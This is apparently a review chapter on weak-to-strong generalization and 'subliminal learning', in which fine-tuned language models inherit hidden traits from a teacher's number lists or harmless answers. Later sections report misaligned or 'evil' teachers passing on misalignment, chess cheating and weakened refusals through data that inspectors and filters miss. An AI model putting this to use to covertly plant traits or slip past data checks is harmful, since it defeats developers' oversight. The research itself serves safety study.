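If the student copies every label, *c* and *e* are both 1, so its accuracy is *a* and its PGR is 0. In an invented example, the teacher is right 70% of the time (*a* = 0.7), and the student agrees with 95% of the teacher's correct answers (*c* = 0.95) but only 60% of its errors (*e* = 0.6). The student's accuracy is 0.665 + 0.12, or 78.5%. It beats the teacher because it corrects more errors than it adds.

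The students copied some of the teacher's errors. Their agreement with the teacher was often higher than the teacher's accuracy, so they must have agreed with some of its wrong answers. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to fit the labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that one pretrained model's mistakes are hard for another to learn from limited data. The correct labels may be easier to learn because they fit a distinction the student already makes.

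Longer training made the copying worse when the teacher was much weaker than the student. On reward modelling, the student's accuracy against the correct answers often rose and then fell before the end of the first pass through the training set. Stopping each run at its best point would have raised PGR by about 0.05 for reward modelling and 0.15 for the language tasks. Finding that point requires the correct answers, so these gains measure the damage but don't provide a remedy.

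Another experiment supports the idea that weak labels bring out something already in the student. Burns and colleagues trained simple classifiers, using correct labels, to read answers from a large model's final activations. On a subset of the language tasks, the classifiers averaged 72% accuracy with the base model and 78% after the model was fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Fine-tuning on weak labels had therefore made correct answers easier to read from the activations. The classifiers trained on the fine-tuned student's activations were also more accurate than the student's own answers.

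### The confidence loss

To reduce the copying, Burns and colleagues let the student's own opinion count as part of the label. If *f*_w(*x*) is the teacher's probability of "yes" for question *x*, the student trains towards

$$(1-\alpha)\,f_w(x) + \alpha\,\hat f_t(x)$$

Here *f̂*_t(*x*) is the student's current prediction, rounded to 1 if it is above a threshold *t* and to 0 otherwise. Over the first fifth of training, the weight α rises from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student's prediction for "yes" is well above the threshold. The target is 0.3 when α is 0, but it rises to 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825, when α is 0.75, so training then strengthens the student's disagreement with the teacher.

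With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the method raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. GPT-4 supervised this way by a GPT-2-level model typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. For smaller students, the method did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. It depends on knowing roughly how often each answer should occur, because the threshold is set so that half of each batch counts as "yes". This is practical only when there are few possible answers.

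Burns and colleagues tried other remedies, with mixed results. On chess, PGR improved when they had a small model teach a slightly larger one, which then taught a still larger one. This chain helped little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. Training the student first on the text of the chatbot answers, without the preferences, raised PGR on reward modelling by 0.1 to 0.2.

They also give two reasons the experiments may overstate how well the method works. Future models may be much better at predicting what people would say than GPT-4 was at predicting a small model's labels, and so may copy human errors more easily. The students had also probably seen similar questions, with human answers, in pretraining. To test the second concern, they used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to teach a vision model pretrained without any labels. The teacher was right on 56.6% of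 images and the student on 64.2%, for a PGR of 0.415.

### Labels and free text

None of these students learned from full written answers. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information. A 200-token answer carries 200 bits if the student's loss averages one bit per token, and most of those bits concern wording, order and tone. The student can learn little from yes-or-no labels except which questions the teacher answers "yes". For the language and reward tasks, Burns and colleagues replaced the layer that produces words with one that outputs only one or two numbers.

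Most of a weak teacher's labels agree with a distinction the student can already make, so the mistakes are a minority signal. In free text, the teacher's manner appears in every example, and nothing in the data counters it. If the student's skill depends on its usual way of reasoning, copying that manner can reduce the skill even where the text contains no mistakes. The confidence loss has no simple equivalent for free text, because there is no known proportion of "correct" answers among all the possible continuations of a sentence. A high PGR on labels is therefore poor evidence about what happens when a strong model trains on a weak model's prose.

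### Weak answers as a pointer to a concept

*A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) studies the free-text case. It treats the strong model as a mixture of "concepts", such as the personas it could adopt. Each concept *k* has a weight α_k and a mapping β_k from questions to answers. Alignment means putting all the weight on the desired concept. The weak teacher uses the right concept but carries it out badly. This framework separates disposition from capability more sharply than real models do, but it gives a precise form to the question of whether the student can learn the teacher's choice of concept without its poor execution.

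Ordinary fine-tuning can't do this in their model. Let ε_w be the teacher's error and ε_s the untrained student's error, both measured against ideal answers in the desired concept. If η is the strength with which training holds the student near its starting point, the expected squared error is at least

$$\frac{\epsilon_w^2 + \eta^2 \epsilon_s^2}{(1+\eta)^2}$$

The student inherits all of the teacher's error when η is 0 and keeps its own error when η is very large. Values in between blend the two errors, and more training data never reduces the bound to zero.

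Their alternative, which they call refinement, begins with the strong model before any fine-tuning. The researchers put a few of the teacher's answers in its prompt, ask it a new question, and collect the answer it writes. They then fine-tune the strong model on these new answers. In the theory, the examples change the weight of each concept to

$$\hat\alpha_k \propto \alpha_k \exp\Big(-\sum_j (y'_j - \beta_k^\top x_j)^2\Big)$$

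where *y*′_j is the teacher's answer to question *x*_j and β_kᵀ*x*_j is the answer that concept *k* would lead one to expect. A concept loses weight with every example it fits badly. Suppose a model starts with a weight of 0.01 on talking like a pirate, and each teacher answer is 20 times likelier under that persona than under the ordinary one. After five answers the odds favour the pirate by about 32,000 to 1. A factual mistake in one of the answers hardly affects the comparison, because it is about equally unlikely under either persona.

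One example shows the intended effect. Falcon-7B, answering as a pirate, said that John Wayne played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. After reading other answers by Falcon-7B, GPT-3.5 also answered as a pirate, but correctly named Paul Newman.

### The pirate experiment

Four weak models, Falcon-7B, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B, answered general questions after being told to talk like a pirate. The students fine-tuned on these answers were GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, both stronger than the teachers and unrelated to them. The students were not told to talk like a pirate in training or testing, so any pirate talk had to come from the training answers. GPT-4o then graded each student's answers to 100 questions from each of two tests, scoring content and style separately from 1 to 10.

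Students trained directly on the weak answers picked up the voice but scored well below the untrained models on content, and their scores were lower when the teacher's answers were worse. The original GPT-3.5 listed several words when asked what rhymes with "instruct". After training on Falcon's answers, it greeted the user in a pirate's voice and gave no rhymes. The trained model's answer on how porcupines attack repeated the myth that they shoot their quills, and scored 8.25 for style and 3.15 for content.

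Students trained on refined answers instead had content scores close to or above those of the untrained models. Somerstep and colleagues also compared refinement with versions of two earlier remedies, the chain and the confidence loss, using GPT-4o-mini as the student. In the chain, the weak model taught GPT-3.5, which then taught GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI's interface doesn't allow a custom loss, so they replaced the confidence loss by pairing every weak answer with one of the student's own. The scores are for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and the content score is listed before the style score.

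| Weak teacher | Refined answers | Chain through GPT-3.5 | Weak answers plus the student's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 7.33 / 7.99 | 3.79 / 8.42 | 7.92 / 2.38 |
| Gemma-2B | 7.07 / 7.70 | 5.29 / 8.47 | 6.45 / 5.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.07 / 7.85 | 3.12 / 7.87 | 7.18 / 3.57 |
| Falcon-7B | 7.58 / 5.70 | 2.88 / 4.49 | 6.14 / 3.57 |

In the Llama-2 row, refinement and the chain produced nearly the same style score, but content was almost twice as high with refinement. The low content scores therefore don't come from the judge penalizing pirate style. Adding the student's own answers preserved content but weakened the persona.

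Refinement raised content scores more than it lowered style scores. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, it averaged 8.2 for content and 5.7 for style across the four teachers, compared with 5.2 and 7.0 for the chain. In a variant that recovered some of the lost style, the strong model first described the teacher's manner in a sentence, then answered the questions with that description in its prompt.

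This experiment complicates the claim that dispositions transfer more readily than capabilities. Students trained directly on weak text picked up the persona, but the quality of their answers also fell. The persona transferred without that drop in quality only when the student wrote the training answers. Refinement both reduces errors and puts the answers in the student's own words. Either change could explain the recovered content, and the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

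The same pattern held for mathematics. GPT-3.5 often did substantially worse after training on solutions from weak models, even though those models had been fine-tuned on correct solutions. Training on refined solutions improved its performance, but GPT-4o-mini gained little even from those.

Somerstep and colleagues conclude that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only when the trained student outperforms both its teacher and its own untrained version.

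### When the errors change the concept

Another experiment tested a preference closer to a social value. The training text was a set of short biographies of 52 women in jobs such as engineer and physicist. An OpenAI model had deliberately inserted factual errors to simulate a weak teacher, but the text didn't come from a less capable model. The researchers measured accuracy on a 10-point scale and how often new stories about people in these jobs had a woman as the main character.

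| Student and training text | Accuracy | Share of stories about women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, untrained | 8.97 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, corrupted biographies | 7.80 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, corrected biographies | 9.03 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini, untrained | 8.76 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini, corrupted biographies | 6.81 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini, corrected biographies | 8.77 | 0.98 |

Because every training biography was about a woman, the transfer fraction for GPT-3.5 was 1.0 with the corrupted text and 0.86 with the corrected text. GPT-4o-mini started too close to 1 for its transfer fraction to mean much.

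Here the students were simply told to improve each biography. Somerstep and colleagues avoided asking them to infer the underlying values from examples, because that had backfired. The biographies misstated what the women had achieved, and the strong model treated these errors as part of the concept and picked up "toxic values". The theory assumes that a weak teacher's errors don't point to some other concept. That is reasonable for the pirate and actor examples, but less so for values, because a good attitude expressed clumsily can be mistaken for a bad one.

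Correction could also leave factual errors in place. In one corrupted biography, an engineer's part in saving Apollo 13 became the rescue of a stranded ship called *Arctic Explorer 13*. The corrected version restored her profession but kept the invented ship.

### The limits of refinement and the role of pretraining

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, extended the theory and found that refinement introduces an error. The strong model can't identify the concept with certainty from a handful of examples, so it gives some weight to the wrong ones. If it gives 5% to its ordinary persona, about one refined answer in twenty will be in that persona, and a student that learns the refined answers perfectly will reproduce that proportion. Refining a million answers instead of a thousand doesn't reduce the error. In the 2024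 theory too, the error shrinks as the prompt includes more examples, but it remains with any fixed number. The lower style scores after refinement are at least consistent with this.

The 2025 paper also describes a procedure that would remove the error by estimating how the weak examples blur the concepts together and then reversing the blur. The researchers use it to show that better methods could exist, but they consider it too idealised for practical tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

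Both theories assume that the strong model already contains the desired concept. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how the strong model acquires it. In the paper's simplified model, the correct answer to an input depends on one direction *v*\* in a space of *d* dimensions, and the student must turn its own direction *w* towards *v*\*. When *d* is 10,000, a random direction has a correlation of around 0.01 with *v*\*, so the two are nearly perpendicular. If the concept is hard enough, a student that starts from a random direction learns essentially nothing, even from correct labels.

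Pretraining can place the student much closer. Within a certain angle of *v*\*, the average gradient *g* from the weak labels satisfies

$$\langle g,\; w - v^* \rangle \ge \mu \lVert w - v^* \rVert^2 - \phi \lVert w - v^* \rVert$$

where μ measures the pull towards the correct direction and φ limits the bias that the weak teacher adds. The right-hand side is positive when the distance between *w* and *v*\* exceeds φ/μ. Training is then sure to move the student towards the truth, despite the errors in the labels. Closer than that, the teacher's bias can cancel the pull. The student therefore improves and then levels off, and a worse teacher stops it sooner.

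The proof guarantees this only for students that start within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the correct direction, depending on the network's activation function, but in simulations the result held up to about 50 degrees. Yao and colleagues then tested hundreds of checkpoints saved during the pretraining of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models. Early checkpoints failed to outperform their weak teachers, and the ability appeared fairly abruptly later in pretraining. It also correlated with how clearly the models represented concepts as single directions in their activations. For values, this suggests that a weak teacher can bring out a distinction the student learned to make in pretraining, but may be unable to teach it a new one.

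### Safety, toxicity and fairness

Few weak-to-strong experiments measure anything like a value. The "safety" task on which Ye and colleagues found a PGR of 0.18 tested only whether models could recognise unsafe prompts. When they combined the votes of several weak teachers trained on different samples of the data, the teachers' score rose by 0.006 and the student's by only 0.004, so PGR fell to 0.17. In one example, teacher and student both failed to recognise an unsafe prompt and answered it.

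Their toxicity experiment is closer to a test of disposition, because the models wrote free text. The weak teacher first trained on non-toxic continuations, and the student then trained on the teacher's text. The student ended up less toxic than the teacher, with a PGR of 0.63 when calculated from the study's scores, not the reported 0.37. Without the student's score before training, we can't tell how much of its low toxicity came from the teacher.

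Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, tested fairness, robustness and privacy with a 14-million-parameter Pythia model as the teacher and a 410-million-parameter one as the student. The models belong to the same family but don't share a base. For fairness, they used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and measured unfairness as the gap between the rates at which the model predicted a high income for men and for women. They added a regularisation term to the training loss to penalise predictions that varied with sex.

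Without a fairness penalty, the student was as unfair as its teacher. When only the teacher trained with the penalty, both became fairer, but the student did not surpass the teacher. Pawelczyk and colleagues count this as a failure because they wanted students that do better than their teachers. For someone who wants to install a disposition, it is a modest success, because the student became fairer without a fairness penalty in its own loss. When the student also trained with the penalty, it became fairer than the teacher. The student's penalty must explain part of that improvement, but the experiment doesn't show how much the fair teacher added, because no student trained with the penalty on labels from a teacher trained without it.

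Robustness, measured here as accuracy on reworded or deliberately misleading inputs, is more of a capability. Students were more robust than their teachers even with no regularisation. When only the teacher was regularised, the student scored 75% on texts in an altered style, compared with 72% for the teacher, but it no longer beat the teacher on misleading inputs. When both were regularised, the student beat a teacher with 14 million parameters on misleading inputs, but not one with 70 million. The gains in fairness and on misleading inputs came with a drop of at most 1.5 points in accuracy on the task itself.

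Privacy, measured by how much of the Enron company's emails a model could reproduce after training on them, did not transfer from teacher to student. Regularising the teacher lowered its rate from 18% to 14%, but the student's rate barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Regularising the student too lowered its rate to 26%, still well above the teacher's. The student trained on a separate set of emails and, being larger, memorised more of them. Privacy in this sense depends on what a particular model has stored, so a teacher cannot pass it on through its outputs. The version published the following year, by Sun, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), reached the same conclusions about all these properties.

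### Learning from a weak teacher on the student's own text

In refinement, the student writes the training answers, and the teacher contributes nothing after that. In on-policy distillation, the teacher supplies token probabilities for the text the student writes, so the weak teacher never has to write a solution or supply a fact.

Refusals learned this way from Shang and colleagues' weak teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, survived later mathematics training much better than refusals learned from text it had written. For the larger, unrelated Llama-3-8B, however, the gain after that training was only about five percentage points, and most of the model's compliance with harmful requests remained.

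This kind of training may also protect a strong student's knowledge. It barely reinforces tokens the student would hardly ever write, so Tang and Yang's students learned few new facts from it. That was a drawback with their stronger teachers, but with a weak teacher it should prevent the student from learning many false claims it would not have made itself. It would also prevent the student from learning a good response it never tries, such as a refusal in a situation where it always complies.

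## Hidden traits that pass between models with a common origin

Most of the traits described so far were visible in the training signal, for example as pirate talk in an answer or as a teacher's probability for a refusal. In subliminal learning, the student picks up a trait from text that shows no sign of it. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) named this effect and found that it depends on the teacher and student having a common origin.

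### An owl preference in lists of numbers

In the main experiment, the researchers gave one copy of a model, the teacher, a system prompt to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers such as 285, 574, 384. They kept only answers in a strict numerical format. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on those answers without the owl prompt, and asked it about its favourite animal in many ways. The student favoured owls substantially more than the original model did, and more than a control student trained on numbers from a teacher without the owl prompt.

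In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran their own version of the experiment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct until it mentioned owls in every answer about animals, whereas the original model never did in 300 answers. A format filter removed 23–38% of the number lists, and each student trained on 10,000 of the rest. Students with the same base model, trained only on this teacher's numbers, mentioned owls in 55.6% of their answers, a transfer fraction of 0.56.

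Cloud and colleagues got the same effect with other animals and trees, and with computer code and written reasoning as the training text. They also had a misaligned teacher, fine-tuned on insecure code, write out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and kept only reasoning that was correct and looked harmless. The student trained on this reasoning still became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not. Neither people inspecting the data nor language models prompted to look for the trait could reliably find it.

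The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models. Training on numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were an exception and passed preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. According to Nature Asia's account of the version published in *Nature* in 2026, favourite animals and trees are simple traits, and more complex ones need further study.

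### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem for the case where teacher and student start with the same parameters, θ₀. Let *f*(*x*; θ) be the list of numbers a network outputs for input *x*. The teacher takes one small training step Δ_T towards its trait, which changes its outputs by approximately

$$f(x;\theta_0+\Delta_T) - f(x;\theta_0) \approx J(x)\,\Delta_T$$

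where *J*(*x*), the Jacobian, records how much each output changes when each parameter changes slightly. The student, still at θ₀, now takes a gradient step that reduces the squared distance between its outputs and the teacher's. That distance comes entirely from *J*(*x*)Δ_T, so with learning rate η the student's step is

$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J(x)^\top J(x)\,\Delta_T$$

The inner product of the two steps is positive when they point in broadly the same direction and zero when they are perpendicular. Here it is

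$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\,\lVert J(x)\Delta_T\rVert^2 = \eta \sum_i \big(J(x)\Delta_T\big)_i^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

Each term is the square of the change in one of the teacher's outputs, so none can be negative, whatever *x* is. If the teacher's step lowered its loss on questions about owls, then, to first order, imitating the teacher on numbers cannot raise the student's loss on those questions. The argument also works for token probabilities and the usual training loss, because the sum of squares then becomes a variance, which can't be negative either.

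Suppose instead that the student has the same architecture but starts from different parameters, φ₀. Its step becomes

$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J_S^\top\big[\,f(x;\theta_0) - f(x;\varphi_0) + J_T\Delta_T\,\big]$$

The difference between the first two terms in the bracket is the difference between the two original models, which has nothing to do with the trait. The trait's contribution to the inner product is now

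$$\eta\sum_i (J_S\Delta_T)_i\,(J_T\Delta_T)_i$$

This is no longer a sum of squares, so it can be negative. For example, if the teacher's step changes its two outputs by 3 and −2, the sum with a shared start is 9 + 4 = 13. But if the same step would change the student's outputs by −1 and 2, the sum is −3 − 4 = −7, and the student moves away from the trait. When the two models differ in size, the student has no parameters that correspond to Δ_T, so the inner product isn't defined.

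A shared start does not guarantee a visible effect, because the inner product can be zero. For a single step, *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) derives a similar result and adds that the network must process the training input and the trait input with some of the same features. The theorem also covers only one small step, and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the two directions need not stay aligned over many steps. According to *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher that has moved further from the start sends a clearer signal at first, but the student may recover a smaller share of the change.

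The theorem also does not cover the teacher in the main experiment. That teacher gets its trait from a prompt about owls, so it has the same parameters as the student before training, and Δ_T is zero.

### The student learns a steering vector

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation that covers prompted teachers. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's internal activations while it runs, to push its behaviour towards some trait. If *h* is the original model's activation, the teacher's vector is the average shift that the trait prompt causes:

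$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \text{mean}_x\,\big[\,h(\text{trait prompt}, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\,\big]$$

The student's vector is the average shift that fine-tuning causes, measured with a neutral prompt before and after training. During training, the student's vector turned towards the teacher's. Students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher showed almost no such alignment.

Blank and colleagues then intervened on the vectors, mainly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both teacher and student. When they removed the teacher's vector while it wrote its numbers, the trait almost entirely failed to pass on, even with the prompt still in place. When they replaced the prompt with the vector, the trait passed on. Undoing the student's shift along its own vector removed more than half of the acquired behaviour, and Blank and colleagues don't claim that the vector accounts for all of it. For a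 different model, Molmo2-O-7B, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that students moved 26% of the way along the teacher's direction.

The explanation predicts which traits will transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector to the original model did not make it name the animal, and students did not acquire the preference from numbers either. The explanation also suggests why the effect fails when the base models differ. An "owl" vector makes a model talk about owls, but it also slightly changes which numbers the model picks, in a way specific to that model. Filtering removes any mention of owls but keeps these changes in the numbers. A student with the same base can reproduce the numbers by learning the vector, but the same numbers don't push a different model toward any particular trait. Vectors taken from OLMo-3-7B made Qwen's number lists harder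 to predict.

### Which tokens carry the signal

Most of the digits in a list are the same whichever animal the teacher prefers. But after "412, 5", an owl-loving teacher might write 3 and a cat-loving one 8. The digit at that position is a divergence token, meaning a token that teachers with different traits would predict differently. The student can learn something about which teacher it has only from these tokens. Schrodi and colleagues proposed this explanation. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaving divergence tokens out of the training loss eliminated the effect. The same masking can be applied to ordinary answers.

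Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, masked only the first divergence token in each list, under 6% of the tokens. The preference score fell from 2.0 to 1.1 with 10,000 lists, but only from 8.5 to 7.1 with 60,000. Later tokens must therefore carry much of the signal, though some are presumably divergence tokens too.

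Findings differ more on whether the order of the numbers matters. Shuffling the numbers across a teacher's answers largely destroyed the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma, which suggests that the signal lies in the sequence. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced every number with a random one, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. These artificial lists kept 40–92% of the effect in Pythia-160M, a small base model, and 5–36% in OLMo-1B. The signal seems to lie in different features of the data for different models, so a developer can't count on one method of scrambling to remove it.

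### Is it an artefact of LoRA?

Most of these experiments used LoRA, whose rank is the number of directions in which training can change a layer's output. Nief and colleagues found that the effect rises and then falls as the rank increases. In Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64, but a preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. When they trained all the parameters, the effect disappeared. They conclude that the effect is a fragile by-product of LoRA.

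The effect also depended heavily on the prompt. A student trained under Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers at the best rank, but in only 12.9% when tested with no system prompt. Before training, it mentioned them in 8.9%. Much of the learned change was active only at the word "Qwen" in the default prompt.

Blank and colleagues also saw no effect with full fine-tuning, but they treat low rank as part of the mechanism and add a second condition, training with Adam. The push along the teacher's vector is small but consistent, and under plain gradient descent a few parameters with very large gradients can outweigh it. Adam, the usual training algorithm, scales each parameter's update separately, so the small push can accumulate.

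Later results suggest that neither condition is strictly required. Tang and colleagues transferred a preference in Pythia-160M with full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent, after raising the learning rate. Dong and colleagues got transfer with full fine-tuning when they replaced the numbers with filtered answers to general instructions. The two explanations also rest on conflicting observations, since Nief and colleagues saw no effect in Llama-3.1-8B and Blank and colleagues did. Low rank clearly makes the effect easier to produce from numbers in 7-billion-parameter models, but a developer who trains all the parameters on ordinary text may still produce it.

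### Skills pass through the same channel

The theorem does not distinguish preferences from skills, and Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond Owls* that skills can transfer too. They trained a Qwen3.6-35B-A3B teacher to count letters in a phrase, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 95.2%. They then trained a student with the same base on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to general instructions, with anything about counting or spelling removed. The student reached 59.8%, a transfer fraction of 0.48. In a version with a different LoRA setting, the student reached 44.1%, while a control student trained on the original model's answers stayed at 26.6%.

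Another experiment tested a disposition to cheat. A Qwen3.6-27B teacher, steered to cheat in a chess game it could not win honestly, wrote lists of numbers. Students with the same base model were trained on the teacher's token probabilities for those lists. They tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The teacher cheated in nearly all of its games, so the transfer fraction is about 0.53. The two experiments differ too much for a precise comparison, but they show no sign that dispositions transfer better than skills this way.

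A harder skill transferred only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities. The teacher had learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, explaining 92% of their variation. A student that learned from the teacher's probabilities on unrelated text explained 38%. A student that saw only the words the teacher wrote, as in SFT, learned only the answer format.

The steering-vector explanation doesn't explain these skills well. A single vector may be enough to produce a preference for owls but not a procedure such as counting letters. Dubiński and colleagues optimised a single vector directly on the letter-counting task, and it reached only 48.8%. On phrases with more of the target letter than any in the teacher's training, the student was right 11.1% of the time, while the model steered with the vector was never right.

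### Neighbouring traits and the amount of data

A student may acquire something close to the teacher's trait instead of the trait itself. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers a preference *z*, such as a favourite colour, and measured how training changed the student's probability *p* of every possible answer *z*′:

$$SL(z,z') = \text{mean}_q\,\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}(z' \mid q)}{p_{\text{before}}(z' \mid q)}$$

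The average is over ten questions *q* about the student's preference. A teacher that liked emerald raised the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". The teacher and student shared a base model in all 900 combinations of teacher and setting. In 75.3% of the 900, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own. In 56.4% of the 900, an answer from the same group as the teacher's, such as another colour of similar hue, gained more. If values behave like colours, a teacher that carefully distinguishes harmful from harmless requests might pass on only general caution.

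More training data can make a student more likely to acquire its teacher's specific preference. Dong and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a preference for each of 16 animals and trained copies of the same model on lists of numbers it generated. With 1,000 lists, the student's preference for the intended animal rose more than its preference for any other in only 2 of the 16 cases, and a teacher that liked tigers might produce a student that liked lions. With 40,000 lists, the intended animal came first in 14 cases. Repeating the same lists did not have the same effect as adding new ones, so the improvement comes from more independent samples.

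Harmful traits also grew with the amount of training data. Dong and colleagues prompted a teacher model to be evil and trained a student only on the lists of numbers it produced. An automatic judge rated 10.7% of the student's answers to open questions as unsafe after 10,000 lists, 23.0% after 20,000 and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for a control student. A developer who tests a small sample of training data before using the full set could therefore miss most of the effect. The student was no less likely than before to open its response to a harmful request with a refusal, so a developer who tested only for refusals would have missed the change.

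### Ten generations

Developers sometimes train a model on the output of another model that was itself trained on a model's output. Vo and colleagues imitated this with a chain of ten students, each a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained only on filtered numbers generated by the model before it. Owls appeared in all of the original teacher's answers, 55.6% of the first student's and 21.1% of the tenth's, so most of the drop came at the first step.

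Vo and colleagues also measured how far each student's activations had moved along the direction that separates an owl-loving teacher from the original model. The tenth student's had still moved 58% of the way to the teacher's, even though it mentioned owls much less often. With the system prompt removed, it never mentioned owls, but its activations were still shifted in that direction on all 20 test questions. When they added the difference between this student's activations and the original model's to the original model, it started to mention owls, with or without the system prompt. A trait can therefore be present in a model that passes every behavioural test for it.

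The figures are averages over three chains. For two of these, the researchers picked the teachers because most of the teachers' output passed the filter. In another chain, the teacher mostly wrote words instead of numbers, so the filter left little to train on and the preference disappeared immediately. The decay rate is therefore specific to these chains.

### Losing refusals through harmless answers

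*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* measured the effect with refusals, which are closer to values than favourite animals are. The researchers computed a refusal direction *v*, of the kind that Budathoki and colleagues used, for each of two models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They steered each model away from refusing by replacing its activation *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α is negative. The steered teachers answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and the researchers trained copies of the same models on the answers.

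Control students trained on the unsteered model's answers to the same prompts, to account for refusals lost through fine-tuning itself. The transfer ratio, which is the transfer fraction with that loss subtracted, is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{student of steered teacher} - \text{control student}}{\text{steered teacher} - \text{unsteered teacher}}$$

The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each model complied with. It leaves out the weakest steering, which changed the teachers too little to give a reliable ratio.

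| α | Llama teacher | Qwen teacher | Llama student | Qwen student | Llama τ | Qwen τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 | – | – |
| −0.10 | 14 | 23 | 1 | 12 | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| −0.15 | 45 | 59 | 5 | 25 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| −0.20 | 94 | 83 | 25 | 41 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| −0.25 | 97 | 92 | 33 | 60 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The Llama students kept nearly all their refusals until the teacher had lost almost all of its own, while the Qwen students lost some at each step. The same α may not affect both models equally, but the difference remains when the teachers are about equally damaged. The Llama student complied with 25 requests when its teacher complied with 94, and the Qwen student complied with 60 when its teacher complied with 92. The researchers suggest that Llama's safety training is more robust, but this is a guess based on only two models.

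The transfer also may not have been hidden. The training text consisted of ordinary answers, and the filter removed only broken ones. A teacher steered away from refusing may give fewer warnings or use a more compliant tone even when the question is harmless, and a student could learn that from the visible text. The researchers also did not test a teacher steered in a random direction, so part of the drop in refusals could come from any disturbance to the teacher. Finally, the experiment shows only that a student can learn to refuse less. It does not show whether a cautious teacher's harmless answers could make a compliant student refuse more, which a developer who wants to install values would need to know.

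### A weak teacher and a strong student

A strong student usually has more parameters than its weak teacher and was pretrained separately. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect hidden transfer, and the steering-vector explanation gives a reason to expect little. The effect should be weak unless another mechanism is involved.

The most direct test supports this. Tang and colleagues tried to pass animal preferences between Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, in both directions, using lists of numbers. In 18% of runs, the student had a stronger preference than any control student, and the typical gain in those runs was 1.9 percentage points. When teacher and student were the same model, the figures were 97% and 35.3 points. Some of the larger gains between different Pythia models appeared only after training had gone on long enough to damage the student's general use of language.

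The small model was a more effective teacher when it supplied token probabilities for text the student wrote. In this setup, Pythia-160M passed a preference for bears to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters, although it picked up little from any of them. But most of this transfer was probably not hidden. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the loss, in a variant of the method that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, almost nothing passed from the 160M model to the 410M one. The 410M model had mainly learned from the teacher's raised probabilities for animal names, which ordinary SFT wouldn't have shown it.

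However, hidden traits can sometimes pass between models with different bases. Dong and colleagues told a Qwen teacher that it was GPT, Claude or another model, then trained a Gemma student on lists of numbers the teacher generated. With enough lists, between 20,000 and 100,000, the student ranked the false identity first for all five names they tried. The control was a student trained on numbers from the same teacher without the false identity. Animal and plant preferences transferred between model families more weakly and less reliably. Dubiński and colleagues found no transfer of letter counting from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, which is similar in size but has a different base. They used only 11,000 answers, however, so some of the reported failures might reflect too little data.

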